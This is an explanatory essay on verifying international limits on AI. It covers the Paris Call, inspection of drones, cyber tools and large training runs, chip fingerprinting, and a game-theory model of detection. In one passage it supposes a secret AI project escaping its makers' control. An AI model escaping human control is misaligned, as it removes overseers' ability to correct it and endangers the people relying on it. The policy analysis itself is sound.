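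Such a limit would also be harder for China to check than for the United States. Anyone can measure an open-weight model, at least if the developer releases the version from before reinforcement learning, so Americans could check much of what Moonshot publishes. China would have to rely on the scores OpenAI reported for its unreleased models.

The companies have meanwhile restrained themselves somewhat. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The companies give something up by taking these steps, but either can reverse them without anyone else's approval.

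### The Paris Call and Guterres's deadline

On 9 November six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that French president Emmanuel Macron had promoted. According to Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, they were Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral.

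The signatories of the Paris Call promise outside testing "where appropriate", ways to shut down AI systems, and shared alerts about serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. It has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a state could comply by doing very little. The promises mostly concern unexpected behaviour, though testing offers some protection against sudden capability gains. Neither the United States nor China signed. The declaration may matter more for the companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic have now promised to alert governments other than their own. OpenAI took 84 days to warn Australia, so prompt alerts would be an improvement.

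On 23 November, two days after the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons ended, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Governments would decide which of the three concerns the framework addressed and what it required, and Guterres cannot oblige them to negotiate. His deadline is ambitious by diplomatic standards, since the conference had just given its experts two years to draft a text on weapons alone, but it is slow compared with the growth in what AI can do. Of the elements he proposed, Washington seems least likely to accept independent oversight.

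### Inspecting a drone

Cold War inspectors could count missiles because missiles are large and silos are hard to move. Inspectors could count drones too, but they could not tell from the count whether a person or software chooses the targets, since an army can change that with a software setting. Brookings describes military AI as software that developers integrate into sensors, data systems and command systems, so the relevant code may not be on the aircraft.

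Inspectors could instead check what happened in particular attacks. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who supported a ban, designed a system of sealed records. For each attack, an army would store the video, the operator's commands and the time. It would immediately give an international body a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The army would keep the file secret, but the body could later ask to see a few files and check that each still matched its fingerprint.

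If an army recorded all its attacks and 5 percent had no human approval, a random sample of 50 records would include at least one violation 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^50). An army that wanted to cheat would leave those attacks out of the records or have a program press the approval button. Inspectors might catch some omissions by comparing the records with wreckage and witnesses' accounts, but not during a war. The fingerprints are ordinary technology, but no two rival armies are known to have tried the whole system.

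Some limits on autonomous weapons would be easier to check because they concern visible things, such as how many long-range drones a country keeps near a border or where it flies armed ones. But these limits would affect piloted drones just as much, so they are a poor substitute for a rule about human control.

### Inspecting cyber tools

An intelligence service can store a cyberweapon on a laptop and copy it in seconds, so inspectors could not check a limit by counting weapons. Inspection can also make a cyberweapon useless, because a country that learns how a rival's tool works can fix the flaw it exploits and search its own systems for earlier uses.

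Cryptographers have solved a small part of this problem. In 2021 researchers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, demonstrated a way to prove that they had a working exploit without revealing how it worked. They used a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets one party prove a statement to another without disclosing anything else. A government could use this technique to prove that it has a particular tool, but to prove that it was complying with a ban it would need to show that it has no others, and no such proof exists for tools it could have hidden anywhere.

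A rule about conduct, like Sisson's, avoids the search for hidden tools, but human approval is hard to verify. After an attack on a power grid, investigators may be able to reconstruct what the agent did, and perhaps who sent it, but any record of whether a human officer approved the attack would be on the attacker's computers. A promise not to attack certain targets is easier to check than a promise to have a person approve such attacks, because the victim can point to the damage.

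### Inspecting large training runs

Training the largest models leaves more evidence. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, which exceeds the average use of 100,000 American homes, and it needs a building, cooling equipment and a grid connection large enough to support it. Satellite images can show much of this, but not whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

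In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit designed a way to find out:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is working on.
2. The developer declares its training runs and keeps a detailed record of them.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and compare their fingerprints with the record.
4. They rerun short stretches of the training to confirm that the record is genuine.

If a developer secretly used 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden run, a sample of 300 chips would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. Sampling works only for chips the inspectors know about.

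*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, in the hope that a cheat who got past one would be caught by another. The layers draw on security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and people, for example through whistleblower protection. Much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined attacker. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are somewhat more optimistic, because physical inspections of data centres can often replace technology that isn't ready.

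| Method | What researchers or companies have shown | What remains a design or a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Outsiders can find large data centres and estimate their size | Telling training from other work |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | It exposed false records for small language models | Use on the largest models, between rivals |
| Signed reports from chips about the software they run | Nvidia sells chips with this feature | Protection against an owner who can take the hardware apart |
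| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Ordinary network equipment can record traffic | Tamper-proof devices that both sides trust |
| Evaluators inside companies | METR has assessed research at Anthropic | Access for a foreign government's inspectors |

The METR case in the last row shows how inspection and secrecy conflict even between parties on good terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information that could speed up its competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

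An agreement could work the same way, with inspectors who see everything and report only whether a country has complied. Each government would have to trust the inspectors, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept an American nonprofit. Nuclear experts have tried to solve this problem with machines. British and Norwegian researchers built a prototype detector that measures a warhead's radiation and shows only a green or red light, hiding the design details. A comparable device for AI would run an agreed test on a secret model and display the result. Each country would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the device or given it the wrong model.

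China may be even more reluctant. Lonergan notes that its leaders think about AI's risks to the party's rule as well as to international security, which would make allowing foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre politically sensitive at home.

Better algorithms also weaken the physical evidence. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 12,500 in two years, drawing about 17.5 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a commercial data centre. A treaty that set its threshold by the number of chips would have to keep lowering it, which would bring in more and more ordinary businesses. A spy who steals a finished model doesn't need to train one. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside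 frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed publishing how it divides its computing between uses. That would help inspectors at declared sites but would not reveal hidden ones.

### How likely detection has to be

Imperfect inspection may still be enough, depending on what a cheat stands to gain. Suppose a government gains g if it cheats unnoticed and loses L if the other side catches it, and the chance of being caught is p. Complying is worth zero. On average cheating is worth (1 − p)g − pL, so the government complies when

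pL > (1 − p)g, or equivalently p > g / (g + L)

Take L as 3, to stand for sanctions, embarrassment and the end of the agreement.

| Gain from undetected cheating (g) | Loss if caught (L) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | More than 25% |
| 3 | 3 | More than 50% |
| 9 | 3 | More than 75% |
| 57 | 3 | More than 95% |

Limited inspections can therefore be enough to protect an agreement about something of modest value. If leaders believe that a breakthrough would be decisive, g becomes very large, and almost no inspection system is good enough unless penalties grow in proportion. To keep the threshold at 25 percent when g is 9, L would have to be 27. But a country that had won a decisive advantage could probably ignore sanctions, so L may well shrink as g grows. If g is 9 and L is only 1, the threshold rises to 90 percent.

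Combining methods helps a good deal. Six independent methods, each with a 20 percent chance of catching a violation, would together catch it 74 percent of the time (1 − 0.8^6), just short of what the third row requires. If one trick defeated several methods at once, the figure would be much lower. Detection also has to come in time, because finding a secret training run after it ends may be no use. If the run lasts three months and inspectors have a 30 percent chance of finding it in any month, they have a 66 percent chance of finding it before it ends.

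The gain from cheating, g, depends on what leaders believe, so the model's implications are less bleak than they look. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests a high g, while someone who takes the warning in *Qiushi* seriously would estimate a lower one. If a secret project had a 50 percent chance of a gain of 9 and a 50 percent chance of escaping its makers' control and causing them a loss of 9, the expected gain would be zero, and the government would have no reason to cheat even if nobody were watching. Persuading both governments that the most advanced systems are dangerous to their owners might improve compliance as much as better inspections would.

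The model sets the value of complying at zero, which leaves out the fear that the other side is cheating. A government that complied while its rival made a breakthrough would be far worse off. Two governments that would both prefer to comply could therefore both cheat out of caution, so inspections would have to deter each from cheating and reassure it that the other is complying. The model also leaves out false alarms. If one government in ten cheats, and inspections catch 75 percent of cheats but also lead to false accusations against 10 percent of honest governments, more than half of all accusations are false.

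A state also contains many actors who make their own decisions. A company might break a limit without telling its government, or a military laboratory might do so without telling the foreign ministry that signed the agreement. Governments that expect to deal with each other for decades may also value a reputation for honesty more than a single-round game suggests.

### Promises that nobody checks

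A common reply to pessimism about verification is that states often keep promises nobody can check, because they gain little by breaking them. In the model, if g is zero or negative, the government complies even when p is zero. Whether this reply applies to a particular promise depends on how much the government would gain by breaking it.

The commitment to human control over nuclear launches holds up fairly well, because leaders want to keep that decision anyway. The United States declared in 2022 that people must take part in critical decisions about using nuclear weapons, and it had agreed with Britain and France to keep human control of launches. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) suggested that these declarations made a joint pledge less attractive to China, because Washington would seem to be persuading Beijing to make a promise that the United States had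 already made on its own. Russia also accepts the substance, though it may not like the wording. In 2026 it told other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces.

However, a government that feared a surprise attack on its leaders might gain from a system that could retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built one in the 1980s, known as Perimeter, but reportedly left the final step to duty officers in a bunker. The Soviets had about as strong a reason to automate as any state is likely to have, and apparently still kept people in charge. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that there may be more room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field. That seems right for the launch decision, but less so for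 early-warning software.

Promises about conventional drones mostly fail the test. An army under heavy jamming gains a great deal if its drones can find targets by themselves, and the chance that anyone could prove it broke a promise is small. If p is 2 percent and L is 3, cheating is worthwhile once g exceeds about 0.06, and the advantage under jamming is surely larger than that. If an army made an unverified promise to keep pilots in control of every strike, it would probably break that promise in the first battle where keeping it meant losing lives.

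Something similar happened with early air power. CNAS (2021) describes how the great powers discussed limits on several new technologies around 1900, with mixed results. In 1899, when nobody could accurately drop explosives from balloons, they agreed not to do so for five years. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, airships and aeroplanes were improving, and France, Germany and Russia declined to sign.

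The United States and China could make a narrower promise that might hold in peacetime: neither country's armed drones would fire on the other's crewed ships or aircraft unless a person approved the shot. Neither country gains much from letting a patrol drone start a war by itself. An attack would be hard to hide because it would leave a damaged ship or a missing aircraft, but the victim might not be able to tell whether a person had approved it. The promise would not limit drones once a war had begun.
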